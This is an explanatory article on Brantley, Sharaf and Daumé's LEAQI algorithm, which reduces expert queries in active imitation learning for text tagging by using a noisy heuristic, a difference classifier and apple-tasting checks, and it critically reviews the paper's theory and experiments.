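# Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance: Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé's method for asking an expert fewer questions

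## Learning from an expert one word at a time

Imitation learning trains a model to make a series of decisions by copying an expert. The expert's time is usually the main expense, so in active imitation learning the training algorithm chooses which decisions to ask the expert about. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), by Kianté Brantley, Amr Sharaf and Hal Daumé III, applies this idea to labelling text and adds a second source of labels that is cheap but error-prone, such as a dictionary or a list of names. Its algorithm, LEAQI (short for Learning to Query for Imitation), asks the expert for a label only on words where it predicts that the two sources would disagree.

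Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé all worked at the University of Maryland, and Daumé also worked at Microsoft Research. They posted the paper as a preprint in May 2020 and presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held online. The first part of Brantley's doctoral thesis, *Expert-in-the-Loop for Sequential Decisions and Predictions* (2021), is also about reducing the number of questions the expert must answer in interactive imitation learning.

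### A sentence as a series of decisions

LEAQI is a method for structured prediction, the task of predicting an output made of interdependent parts. A typical case is named entity recognition, in which a model finds the names in a text and sorts them by type by giving every word a tag. Brantley and colleagues illustrate this with a Wikipedia sentence about the computer scientist Clarence Ellis, who after a Ph.D. "worked at Bell Labs from 1969 to 1972 on probability theory". The full sentence has 17 tokens, counting the comma. "Ellis" should be tagged PER, for a person, and "Bell" and "Labs" should be tagged ORG, for an organisation. The other 14 tokens get an O, for no name. The tags depend on one another because names often span several words, so if "Bell" is tagged ORG, "Labs" is more likely to be ORG too.

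The model tags a sentence from left to right, making one decision per word. In imitation learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Here the action is a tag, and the state is the sentence plus the tags the policy has given so far. In the paper's example, the policy has already tagged nine tokens when it reaches "Labs", and one of those tags is wrong because the policy mistook a word in the opening phrase for a person's name. An expert who looks at this state still answers ORG, because the correct tag for "Labs" does not depend on the earlier mistake.

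Brantley and colleagues call this a "degenerate" form of imitation learning because each action only adds a tag to the list of earlier tags, whereas a learner steering a car changes the road it sees next. In the experiments, the state includes only the previous tag and a numerical representation of the current word, which the pretrained language model BERT computes from the whole sentence.

### Why correct examples are not enough

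Behaviour cloning, the obvious way to train such a policy, is to collect sentences that the expert has tagged correctly and fit the policy to predict each tag from the words and the correct earlier tags. After training, the policy has to rely on its own earlier tags, which may be wrong. It can then reach states for which its training data has no example of what to do.

The problem is much older than LEAQI. Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a vehicle, warned in 1989 that examples of accurate driving were not enough, because the network also had to be shown how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. Brantley quotes the remark in the slides of a later talk, *Learning from Interaction*.

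Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case in numbers. Suppose that a policy errs with probability ε on the states an expert would visit. Over a sequence of T steps it can then make up to T²ε mistakes, where one might have expected Tε. They cite a sequence problem constructed by Matti Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

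T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For a sequence of 20 labels and an error rate of 1 per cent, this comes to about 1.9 wrong labels, whereas 1 per cent of 20 is 0.2.

Mistakes do less damage than that in most real tagging problems. Ross and colleagues also tested handwriting recognition, in which the model reads a word letter by letter, and found only a modest effect. A model that read each letter on its own got 82 per cent of the characters right. Letting it see the previous letter, which was always correct during training, raised this to 83.6 per cent, and training it on its own earlier guesses raised it to 85.5. Ross and colleagues point out that earlier guesses affect only a small part of the input in this task. The same is true of LEAQI's tagger, which sees one previous tag, so compounding errors probably matter less there than the general theory suggests.

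### DAgger and what it costs

The method that produced the 85.5 per cent is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and LEAQI takes over its general structure. DAgger gives the policy practice on the states that its own behaviour leads to. For tagging, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy at all.
2. Let the current policy tag a sentence. In the early rounds the expert's choice may stand in for the policy's on some share of the words, because an untrained policy wanders into states that will not matter later.
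3. Ask the expert for the right tag in every state that came up along the way, and add each state and its answer to the dataset.
4. Retrain the policy on everything in the dataset, old rounds included.
5. Repeat for N rounds and keep the best of the resulting policies.

The third step is the expensive one because the expert answers once for every visited state, even when the policy would have got that word right by itself. The news corpus that Brantley and colleagues use for named entity recognition has 14,987 training examples, with an average length of 14.5 words. A single pass of DAgger over it requires about 217,000 answers, a large share of which would only confirm that an ordinary word is not a name.

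What the expense buys is a guarantee:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy π over a sequence, and J(π*) is the same quantity for the expert π*. T is the length of the sequence, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. ε is the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert on the states that the policy itself visits. In the T²ε bound, ε was measured on the expert's states instead.

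In the proof, the policy tags the first few words of a sentence and the expert tags the rest. The handover starts before the first word and moves right one word at a time. Each move can change the outcome only if the policy and the expert disagree about that word, and a disagreement adds at most u. After T moves, the policy tags the entire sentence alone. The chance of disagreement, averaged over the T positions, is ε, so the moves together add at most uTε.

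This bound holds for any policy with a low error rate on the states it visits. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds such a policy. In the version that Brantley and colleagues quote, ε is the average error of the best policy in the model class over all the states that came up in training. The bound then holds for at least one of the policies that training produces as the number of rounds grows without limit.

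The strength of the guarantee depends on u, and so on how error is measured. If the measure is the average error per word, one wrong tag in a sentence of T words raises it by 1/T, so u is 1/T. The extra error is then at most (1/T) × T × ε, or ε. If the policy disagrees with a faultless expert on 5 per cent of the states it visits, it mislabels at most 5 per cent of the words, however long the sentence.

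The guarantee is weaker for the F-score, which two of the paper's three experiments use. The F-score combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. Brantley and colleagues note that u can reach 1 with this measure, in the rare case that a single decision removes the only correct name. With u = 1, sentences of 14.5 words and the same 5 per cent, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.725 out of a maximum of 1, so it rules out very little.

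Later theorists have also studied whether interacting with the expert is worth the effort. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than its reputation suggests. The performance lost to imitation errors grows only linearly with the length of the sequence if training uses the logarithmic loss (a penalty based on the probability that the model gives to the expert's choice), the expert is deterministic, and the model class contains a policy identical to the expert. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this linear growth. But Foster and colleagues measure the expert's effort by the number of complete demonstrations.

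Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labels by individual state, as LEAQI does, and reach a different conclusion. Their variant of DAgger requests one label per round, for a state picked at random from the policy's latest run. It has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning when C is well below R/μ. C is the cost of an interactive label relative to one from a ready-made demonstration, R is the most that a whole sequence can be worth, and μ is the most value that one mistake can lose if the expert then takes over. For tagging, with one point per correct word, R is the sentence length and μ is 1. Interaction should then be worthwhile as long as asking about a word costs well under 14 times as much as reading its tag off an annotated news sentence, which is a generous margin. Both results assume that the model class can reproduce the expert exactly, and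 nothing ensures this for LEAQI, which trains only a final layer on top of BERT.

### Asking only when the policy is unsure

Even a favourable price per label leaves open which labels to buy. Active learning is the general name for methods that let the learner choose, and a common choice is to request labels for the examples on which the model is least certain. LEAQI takes its version from Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*. For each word, the algorithm seeks a label with probability

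b / (b + z).

LEAQI seeks a label with probability b/(b + z), where z is the gap between the scores of the policy's two highest-scoring tags and b is a positive constant. A larger b makes the algorithm seek labels more often. Brantley and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for b and settled on 0.5. With that value, the algorithm always seeks a label when the two tags tie (z = 0). The probability falls to 0.5 at a gap of 0.5 and to 0.1 at a gap of 4.5. With b = 1.5, the probability at a gap of 4.5 would be 0.25.

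Brantley and colleagues write that "if the model is very uncertain then ρ tends to zero", where ρ is the probability of asking the expert. That is backwards, because a very uncertain model has a z near zero, and the formula then gives a probability near one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe their rule correctly, with labels seldom requested when the margin is large, and LEAQI's pseudocode has the correct formula, so the error is only in the paper's prose. Brantley and colleagues also write that a very certain policy never leads to a question for the expert. The formula makes such questions rare but not impossible, since the probability shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero.

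For simple linear classifiers that choose between two classes, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, with a well-chosen b, the rule gives the same bound on the expected number of mistakes as seeing every label. The best b depends on facts about the data that aren't known in advance, so they also gave a version that adjusts b as it goes. LEAQI keeps b fixed, chooses among as many as 17 tags and trains in a different way, so the proof does not directly apply to it. The gap z also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, the policy would make the same predictions, but a gap of 0.5 would become 5 and the chance of seeking a label would fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. Also, z measures only how strongly the policy prefers a tag, so the tag can be wrong even when z is large.

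DAgger with this rule added, and nothing else, is the baseline that Brantley and colleagues call ActiveDAgger.

### Single words and whole sentences

In much of the earlier work on active learning for language, the algorithm picked a sentence and the expert tagged all of it. For the sentence about Ellis, that means 17 tags, even if the policy was unsure only about "Labs". LEAQI belongs to a second line of work, which requests only parts of the output, and it measures the expert's effort by the number of single words labeled.

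Counting only the labelled words makes the method look somewhat more efficient than it is, because an expert who has to tag "Labs" must still read enough of the sentence to know what it refers to. Brantley and colleagues acknowledge this. They cite a 2008 study by Robbie Haertel and colleagues, who found that effort depends on the number of words labelled plus a fixed amount for reading, and they state that they model only the first part.

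Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) had already used questions about single states in imitation learning. In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, they wanted to reuse the many active learning methods for ordinary classification, where examples are independent of one another. They recognized that they could not simply apply such a method to all possible states. In their example, an active learner that has to balance a bicycle would tend to ask about states in which the bicycle is already falling and no action can prevent the crash, so the expert's answer is useless.

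Their algorithm, RAIL, works in rounds. In each round, an ordinary active learner chooses its questions from the states that the previous round's policy visits, then trains the next policy on the answers. RAIL needs a simulator to find those states. This is a serious requirement for a car or a bicycle, but for tagging it only means running the tagger on a sentence.

*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), the longer journal version, compares the number of answers RAIL needs from the expert with the number needed for passive learning from full demonstrations. Under favourable conditions, RAIL needs on the order of T × log(T³/ε) answers and passive learning needs on the order of T³/ε, where ε is now the total loss one is willing to accept. For 15-word sentences and a tolerated loss of one label per sentence, those expressions come to roughly 120 and 3,400. They leave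 out constants, so they show how the two requirements grow but don't predict actual counts. In the worst case, RAIL can need up to T times as many answers as passive learning.

Judah and colleagues also object that DAgger queries the expert "quite aggressively", since its first round alone takes about as many labels as passive learning and every later round adds more. Brantley and colleagues describe RAIL as similar to ActiveDAgger, except that RAIL accepts any active learning method, while ActiveDAgger always uses the gap between the two top scores. Both algorithms request all their labels from the expert.

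## Deciding when the cheap label is good enough

ActiveDAgger asks the expert only about words on which the policy is not confident. For many of these, a dictionary would have given the same answer. LEAQI tries to avoid those questions by using a heuristic, a cheap source that proposes a label for every word but is often wrong. Brantley and colleagues suggest a rule-based system, a dictionary or an inexpert annotator. For named entity recognition, they match the text against a gazetteer (a list of known names) from Wikipedia. Words that match a name get that name's tag, and all other words get an O.

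One way to use a gazetteer is to add its tag to the policy's input as a feature. The expert still provides every training label, so the gazetteer's errors never become labels, and the policy learns how much to rely on the gazetteer. But each label still requires a question to the expert, so the feature saves effort only if it helps the policy learn from fewer labels. The gazetteer must also be available whenever the finished policy tags new text. Brantley and colleagues run DAgger and ActiveDAgger with this feature as baselines.

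LEAQI instead uses the heuristic's tag as the training label. Each tag it accepts saves a question to the expert, and the finished policy can work without the list. But if an accepted tag is wrong, the policy still learns from it as if it were correct.

To decide which tags to accept, LEAQI trains a second model, the difference classifier, to predict whether the expert and the heuristic would disagree on a given state. It takes the same inputs as the policy, which, by the paper's description, don't include the heuristic's own tag. The classifier therefore has to learn from the word and its context where the gazetteer tends to fail.

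The difference classifier can make two kinds of error. If it predicts a disagreement where there is none, LEAQI asks the expert an unnecessary question and gets a correct label. Predicting agreement where the expert would have disagreed is much worse, because it puts a wrong label in the policy's training data. The paper calls this false agreement a Type II error.

### Why more data does not cure false agreement

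The difference classifier comes from Zhang and Chaudhuri's *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015), which studied ordinary binary classification. In their example, a physician can label medical images correctly at high cost, and a medical resident can label them cheaply with occasional mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri observed that training a difference classifier in the usual way, then using the resident's label wherever it predicts the two will agree, is statistically inconsistent. This means the learner can end up with a worse classifier than it should, however much data it is trained on.

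A cheap labeller's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. A gazetteer that lacks "Ellis" mislabels it every time. Random errors would partly cancel out, because the policy could still learn to recognise a name that was tagged correctly eight times out of ten. On the training text, 88 per cent of the names that Brantley and colleagues' gazetteer proposes are correct, but it finds only 27 per cent of the names, so most of its errors are missed names. If the difference classifier predicts that the expert would agree with the gazetteer on all of these, a corpus ten times as large just gives the policy ten times as many examples of "Ellis" tagged O.

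Zhang and Chaudhuri's first remedy is to cap false agreement. Ordinary training treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, so it would accept one more false agreement to avoid two unnecessary questions. Their method looks for the difference classifier that predicts disagreement as rarely as possible, subject to the condition

false agreements / training examples ≤ ε / (256p).

Here ε is the excess error allowed in the final classifier, and p is the estimated share of examples on which the learner is still unsure. The algorithm halves ε in each round, so undetected wrong labels have less and less effect.

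Enforcing a strict cap takes many expert labels, because the algorithm must verify that false agreement is rare. Over all possible examples, it needs on the order of d/ε expert labels, where d measures how complex the difference classifier may be. The second remedy is to train the difference classifier only where the learner is unsure, meaning on examples where the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. The algorithm doesn't request labels for any other examples, so the difference classifier's errors on them do no harm. This reduces the number of expert labels needed to the order of dp/ε, where p is the fraction of examples on which the learner is unsure. If p is a tenth, this is a tenth of the original number.

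Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that their algorithm, with both remedies, is consistent as long as some difference classifier has few false agreements. It saves expert labels if, for example, the cheap labeller is right about a sizeable fraction of the borderline cases. In the worst case, it needs about as many expert labels as active learning with the expert alone.

LEAQI adopts looser versions of both remedies. Brantley and colleagues train their difference classifier to keep false agreements rare but set no numerical limit, and they use it only on states that the uncertainty rule has selected. In the original method, Zhang and Chaudhuri get answers from both the expert and the weak labeller on a random sample of the uncertain examples, which reveals any false agreement in that sample during training. LEAQI omits this step, which requires extra expert queries, and trains the difference classifier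 only on the expert answers it obtains as it learns.

### One pass over a sentence

LEAQI starts with an arbitrary policy and a difference classifier that predicts disagreement everywhere. At first, then, every label it collects comes from the expert. For each new sentence it does the following:

1. The current policy tags the whole sentence. Unlike DAgger, LEAQI never lets the expert choose some of the tags, because that would cost extra questions.
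2. For each word, the uncertainty rule decides whether to collect a label. If the rule decides against it, LEAQI adds nothing to the training data for that word.
3. If the rule decides to collect a label, the difference classifier predicts whether the expert and the heuristic would disagree.
4. If it predicts disagreement, LEAQI asks the expert. If it predicts agreement, LEAQI usually takes the heuristic's tag but sometimes asks the expert anyway as a check.
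5. The state and the chosen tag go into the policy's training data. If the expert answered, LEAQI also adds a record to the difference classifier's training data, with the state, the heuristic's tag, the prediction and whether the two sources really agreed.
6. At the end of the sentence, LEAQI retrains both models on everything they have accumulated.

In the sentence about Clarence Ellis, if ORG scores far above every other tag for the word "Labs", LEAQI will most likely move on without collecting a label. If the scores are close and the rule selects the word for labeling, the difference classifier predicts whether the expert would agree with the gazetteer's tag, ORG. In the paper's example it correctly predicts agreement, so LEAQI stores ORG as the training label without asking the expert, and the difference classifier gets no new record.

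"Ellis" is harder because the gazetteer tags it O and the expert would tag it PER. If LEAQI collects a label here and the difference classifier predicts disagreement, the expert supplies PER, and the policy and the classifier both gain a correct training example. If the classifier predicts agreement and LEAQI doesn't check with the expert, O goes into the policy's training data. The policy in the paper's example has already tagged "Ellis" correctly, so this label would train it toward the wrong answer, and LEAQI would have no record of the error.

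### Apple tasting

LEAQI faces a problem called one-sided feedback. It asks the expert when the difference classifier predicts disagreement, so it finds out whether that prediction was right, but it never finds out whether an unchecked prediction of agreement was right. If the classifier starts predicting agreement whenever the gazetteer's tag is O, LEAQI stops collecting the evidence that would correct it, and retraining on the old records doesn't help.

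LEAQI runs the difference classifier on every state the uncertainty rule selects, but trains it only on the selected states where the expert answered. A state where the classifier predicts agreement therefore enters the training data only if LEAQI checks it with the expert. This makes Brantley and colleagues' statement that the classifier trains on "exactly the distribution on which it is run" only partly true.

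Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, gave the problem its name. A learner sees apples one at a time and must decide whether to taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a bad apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a paper also titled *Apple Tasting*, point out that spam filtering has the same difficulty, because users often don't look at emails the filter has classified as spam. In LEAQI, tasting means asking the expert, and throwing away a good apple is a false agreement.

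The remedy is to taste some of the apples that look bad. LEAQI uses an algorithm called STAP, from the 2000 paper, and checks a predicted agreement with probability

√((m + 1)/t).

Brantley and colleagues count m and t separately for each heuristic tag. For the tag O, t is the number of records in the difference classifier's training data in which the gazetteer's tag was O, and m is the number of those records on which the difference classifier was wrong. With no mistakes so far, LEAQI checks half of the predicted agreements after 4 records, a tenth after 100 and a hundredth after 10,000. A new mistake raises the rate. In the printed algorithm, m counts both kinds of error, so unnecessary questions about O also lead to more checks on O.

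The formula alone would check common tags too rarely for named entity recognition. Most words are not names, so t grows quickly for O and the checking rate falls. The gazetteer is usually right when its tag is O, but the exceptions are the missed names, and the F-score depends on finding those. Brantley and colleagues therefore skew the probability towards asking the expert. If p is the probability from the formula and w is the tag's share of all the records, the probability of a check becomes

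p^(1 − w).

To get this effect, they draw a random number from a Beta(1 − w, 1) distribution and make a check if the number is at most p. The distribution produces more small numbers as w grows.

Some invented counts show how strong the skew is. Suppose there are 500 records, 400 of them have the tag O, and the difference classifier was wrong on 3 of those 400. The formula gives √(4/400), or 10 per cent. Since w is 0.8, the skew raises this to about 63 per cent. For a rarer tag with 25 records and also 3 mistakes, the formula gives 40 per cent, and the skew raises it only to about 42 per cent.

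With these counts, nearly two thirds of the predicted agreements on O would still require a question to the expert, which removes much of the saving the heuristic was meant to provide. The rate also falls slowly, and would still be about 40 per cent with 40,000 records for O, the same 3 mistakes and the same share of 0.8. Even at 63 per cent, the checks miss about 37 of every 100 false agreements on O, and each of these puts a wrong tag into the training data. Zhang and Chaudhuri's cap limits the proportion of such errors directly, whereas LEAQI's checks only make them less common. The checks still seem worth the extra questions, because the final policy was substantially worse without them on two of the paper's three tasks.

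This account follows the prose of Brantley and colleagues' paper, which describes a procedure that makes sense, rather than the printed pseudocode, which doesn't. The pseudocode uses 1 for a predicted disagreement when it sets up the difference classifier, but for an actual agreement when it records the expert's answer. The line that decides whether to check with the expert is wrong under either meaning. If 1 means disagreement, LEAQI would send every predicted agreement to the expert and use the heuristic for some predicted disagreements. If 1 means agreement, more mistakes would lead to fewer checks. The conference poster adds to the confusion by describing a switch from "disagree" to "agree".

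Random checking has a guarantee in the pure apple-tasting problem. Take a learner that makes at most M₊ unnecessary tastings and wrongly rejects at most M₋ good apples when it sees the truth every time. As Raman and colleagues restate the result of Long and colleagues, a randomized version that sees the truth only when it tastes makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes on average over T apples. With M₊ = 50 and M₋ = 4, this is 450 mistakes in 10,000 apples, or 4.5 per cent, and 4,050 in a million, or about 0.4 per cent. The mistake rate therefore tends to zero as T grows. This result requires a fixed limit on the learner's mistakes under full feedback, and nobody has shown that LEAQI's difference classifier has one.

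Raman and colleagues also proved that, when some rule in the learner's class fits all the labels, the lowest achievable worst-case number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) shows that a learner can do without randomness, though with a somewhat weaker guarantee. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) finds a fourth possible rate, at most logarithmic, for learners that choose the order of their cases.

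### What the theorems leave open

Brantley and colleagues state two theorems for LEAQI, both of which Ross and colleagues had proved in their work on DAgger. According to the first, after N sentences at least one of the policies from training has an expected loss of no more than

ε + reg(N) + √((2/N) log(1/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss measures how far the policy departs from the expert on the states that it visits itself. As in DAgger's bound, ε is the average loss of the best available policy. The regret, reg(N), is a limit on how much worse the successive policies did on average than that best policy. The last term allows for chance and is small in practice. For the 14,987 training examples of the news corpus and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), it is about 0.02.

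Brantley and colleagues note that this bound holds however the policies are trained. That is correct, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the regret being small. DAgger trains on the expert's answer for every state the policy visits, and with a suitable learning method its regret shrinks towards zero as N grows. LEAQI trains on only some of those states, and some of its labels come from the heuristic. If false agreements keep training the policy to tag "Ellis" as O, it will keep doing worse than the best policy on that word, and the regret need not shrink. The second theorem, DAgger's bound on total cost for a growing number of rounds, has no regret term, so it assumes the regret has vanished.

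The paper also defines an error for the best available difference classifier, but this error appears in neither bound. Both bounds would be the same for a difference classifier that always predicted agreement, so a user can't use them to estimate how much a given rate of false agreement would harm the policy. The theorems also don't limit how many questions LEAQI asks the expert, although its purpose is to ask fewer. Brantley and colleagues conclude that if the uncertainty rule and the difference classifier do well on their own tasks, DAgger's analysis ensures that the policy will too.

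Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé explain in a footnote that a stronger result would be hard to prove. Working out how many labels an active learner with a difference classifier needs is "quite involved" even when the examples don't form a sequence, and they cite Zhang and Chaudhuri's analysis as an example. LEAQI adds further complications because each retraining changes which states the policy visits next, and the difference classifier's predictions affect which expert answers it can learn from.

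## What the three labelling experiments found

The theorems do not bound the number of questions put to the expert, so the evidence that LEAQI reduces that number has to come from experiments. Brantley and colleagues tested it on finding names in English news, finding keyphrases in English scientific articles, and tagging parts of speech in Modern Greek, which stood in for languages with little labelled text.

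### Tasks, heuristics and a simulated expert

The expert was a program, not a human annotator. It looked up the correct label for one word at a time in an existing annotated dataset, and each lookup counted as one question. Every method went through the training text once, because the aim was to get an accurate tagger as early as possible. Brantley and colleagues tested the tagger on separate text after every 1,000 words. They ran each method three times and averaged the scores.

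The policy and the difference classifier both used fixed BERT features, so training changed only the last layer. The news task used the standard English BERT, the keyphrase task used a version for scientific text, and the Greek task used a multilingual version.

| | English names | Scientific keyphrases | Greek parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 14,987 | 2,809 | 1,662 |
| Possible labels | 5 | 2 | 17 |
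| Heuristic | Wikipedia name list | Unsupervised keyphrase extractor | Wiktionary dictionary |
| Heuristic's quality | Precision 88%, recall 27%, F 41% | Precision 20%, recall 44%, F 27% | Covers 10% of words, 67% of those correct |
| Score | F-score | F-score | Share of words tagged correctly |

Precision is the share of a system's proposed names that are correct, and recall is the share of the true names that it finds. The F-score combines them as

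F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the name list, this is 2 × 0.88 × 0.27 / 1.15, or 0.41. The result is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so high precision can't make up for missing most of the names. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), who presented the news corpus in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, count a name as correct only if it matches exactly, so a system that tags "Bell" but not "Labs" gets no credit for "Bell Labs".

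The training text contains 23,499 names. At the precision and recall in the table, the name list correctly identifies about 6,300 of them, misses about 17,200, and produces fewer than 900 false matches.

The other two heuristics are weaker. The keyphrase extractor links the words of a document in a graph and ranks them with PageRank. Four out of five phrases it proposes are wrong. The Greek heuristic looks a word up in Wiktionary and takes the first part of speech listed. It tags the 90 per cent of words that aren't there as X, meaning "other", and gives a useful label for only about 7 words in 100.

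### Asking only when unsure

Brantley and colleagues tested whether active learning helps by comparing ActiveDAgger with DAgger, which queries the expert about every word. Active learning did better on all three tasks, and the difference was largest for keyphrases, moderate for Greek and small for names. The active methods also made far fewer queries than the passive ones, and LEAQI made the fewest.

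The paper shows its results only as curves, with no table of the questions saved at a given score, so the scales of the plots allow only a rough guess at the savings. The plots for the main comparison extend to about 200,000 questions for names, 50,000 for keyphrases and 25,000 for Greek. A second set of plots repeats the ActiveDAgger curve but extends to only about 60,000, 25,000 and 15,000. If these show the whole curve, ActiveDAgger asked the expert to label roughly a third of the words in the news corpus and about half, or slightly more, in the other two tasks.

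The top of the scale for names agrees with Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's count of 203,621 words in the training text. One pass of DAgger would query the expert on all of those words. Multiplying the 14,987 examples by the average length of 14.5 words gives about 217,000, which is too high. The average fits the word count only if 946 of the examples, one for each article, are markers and not sentences. For the other two tasks, the sentence counts and average lengths imply about 74,000 and 42,000 words, well beyond the end of the plots, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

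The comparison also leaves out an obvious control, a method that chooses at random which words to ask about. With 1,000 questions, DAgger gets through about 70 news sentences, while a method that asks about roughly a third of the words gets through about 200. The greater variety of text might help even if the method chose those words at random. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) cites several studies in which active learning often failed to beat random choice. Brantley and colleagues' code, in xkianteb's GitHub repository, has a setting for random questions, but they report no results for it.

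### The difference classifier without checks

Brantley and colleagues next test whether the heuristic adds anything to active learning. They compare ActiveDAgger with a version of LEAQI that has apple tasting switched off, so it never checks a predicted agreement.

On names and keyphrases, this version learned very quickly but levelled off at a much lower score than the best methods reached. It held up only on Greek. Brantley and colleagues conclude that, without control of false agreements, the difference classifier "does not fulfill its goals".

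The heuristic's labels probably explain both why the score rises quickly at first and why it levels off low. Each answer from the expert comes with several of these labels, which require no extra questions, so the score climbs steeply with each question. But the wrong labels stay in the training data, which is the failure Zhang and Chaudhuri had predicted.

Comparing LEAQI with and without apple tasting shows that the checks slowed learning on the name and keyphrase tasks but led to a substantially better final policy. Someone who can get only a few expert labels might therefore do better without apple tasting, though it would be hard to know in advance how many labels it takes before the checks help.

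On Greek, apple tasting made little difference. Brantley and colleagues don't say why, but the dictionary may be the reason. Its X label is almost always wrong, so the difference classifier encounters disagreement nearly everywhere and would rarely predict agreement. That leaves few false agreements for the checks to catch.

The same fact limits how many expert queries the dictionary can save. If the words on which the policy is uncertain resemble the rest, the dictionary could correctly supply only about 7 in 100 of the labels LEAQI collects. LEAQI could save more queries than that over ActiveDAgger only by accepting wrong tags. On that assumption, most of LEAQI's advantage over DAgger on Greek must come from the uncertainty rule, which ActiveDAgger also uses.

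That leaves keyphrases as the task where the heuristic was most likely to help. Brantley and colleagues write in their discussion that the difference classifier improves on active learning, but when describing the results they directly compare the full LEAQI with ActiveDAgger only for names, where LEAQI did worse. For the other two tasks, readers have to judge the gap from the curves.

### A heuristic that guesses at random

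Brantley and colleagues also replaced the heuristic with a useless one that picks labels at random, and again compared LEAQI with ActiveDAgger. LEAQI did no worse than ActiveDAgger on any of the three tasks, because the difference classifier soon learned to ignore the heuristic and rely on the expert.

This is reassuring, but the test is easier on some tasks than on others. A random guess agrees with the expert about 6 per cent of the time with 17 labels and 20 per cent of the time with 5, so predicting disagreement everywhere is usually right. The keyphrase task has only two labels, so a guess is right half the time, and only the emphasis on avoiding false agreements pushes the classifier towards the expert. LEAQI still held up on this task, which makes it the most informative of the three results.

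Random errors are also less dangerous than consistent ones, so this result doesn't show that LEAQI can cope with consistent errors such as the names that the name list misses.

### The heuristic as an extra input

The last comparison is between LEAQI and versions of DAgger and ActiveDAgger that take the heuristic's tag as an input feature. Adding the feature sometimes helped a little, but it was less effective than LEAQI on keyphrases and Greek. It didn't help at all on names, though all the methods performed about equally well there.

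Name lists had been more useful to earlier systems. In the 2003 competition on the same corpus, six teams used lists of names as their only extra resource. For the five with a reported figure, errors on the English development text fell by between 1 and 22 per cent. Those systems had no pretrained language model. BERT's representation of a word probably already contains much of the information that a list from Wikipedia could add.

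Brantley and colleagues warn that the difference classifier may be as hard to learn as the task itself for tasks with only two labels, such as word segmentation. Their keyphrase task also has two labels, yet LEAQI's result there was favourable. If the extractor tags a word O and the expert would disagree, the right tag can only be I, so a classifier that could predict every disagreement would, together with the extractor, solve the task. LEAQI's success suggests that a rough difference classifier can still be worth having.

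### Why LEAQI fell short on names

On the name-labelling task, LEAQI learned quickly from few questions but never quite reached ActiveDAgger's score. Brantley and colleagues suspect that the difference classifier became overconfident too soon, especially about the O label, and they link this to a known mismatch between the corpus's development and test texts.

Such a mismatch exists here, because the training and development texts are Reuters stories from the end of August 1996 and the test stories are from that December. The test set is also an odd sample of news. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, found that 101 of its 231 articles were about sport and 73 were almost entirely tables of figures. In a table of football scores, "Chelsea" is an organisation, but there is no surrounding sentence to show that.

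But Brantley and colleagues ran the same test on all the methods, so the mismatch can't by itself explain why LEAQI finished behind ActiveDAgger. It could have affected LEAQI through its difference classifier, whose settings they chose by its results on the August development text. Those settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. The classifier's rate was 0.01, ten thousand times the policy's 0.000001. The higher rate might have helped make the classifier too confident too early, but they report no experiment on names that tests this.

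The scores were low. The scale ends at about 0.7 for names and about 0.4 for keyphrases. In 2003, a program that only looked up names from the training text reached 0.60 on the same news test, and the best competitor reached 0.89. Rueda and colleagues put the best recent results above 0.94. For keyphrases, *SemEval 2017 Task 10* (Augenstein, Das and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition in which the best team scored 0.56 at finding the phrases.

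Low scores are expected from a single pass that trains only one layer, and they don't invalidate the comparison between methods. But they leave open whether LEAQI would help a strong tagger. A strong tagger makes fewer mistakes that a name list could correct, and wrong labels would reduce its accuracy more.

According to the abstract, LEAQI asks the expert far fewer questions than a passive approach and reaches "comparable (or better) accuracies". The reported results support this because the passive approach is DAgger. But ActiveDAgger also asks far fewer questions than DAgger, and it needs no heuristic. On names, ActiveDAgger ended with the better policy, so LEAQI's accuracy there is at best roughly comparable.

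### Settings chosen with labels a user would not have

Brantley and colleagues chose DAgger's settings by trying different combinations on the news corpus's training text and comparing scores on its development text. They then tuned the difference classifier the same way. The tuning relied on more than 250,000 labelled words, which someone trying to save expert labels won't have. Brantley and colleagues call this approach "somewhat optimistic" and add that choosing settings for active learning is extremely hard in practice.

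The optimism mainly affects the results for names, because Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé reused the same settings for keyphrases and Greek without tuning them further. LEAQI did better on those two tasks even without that help, which counts in its favour.

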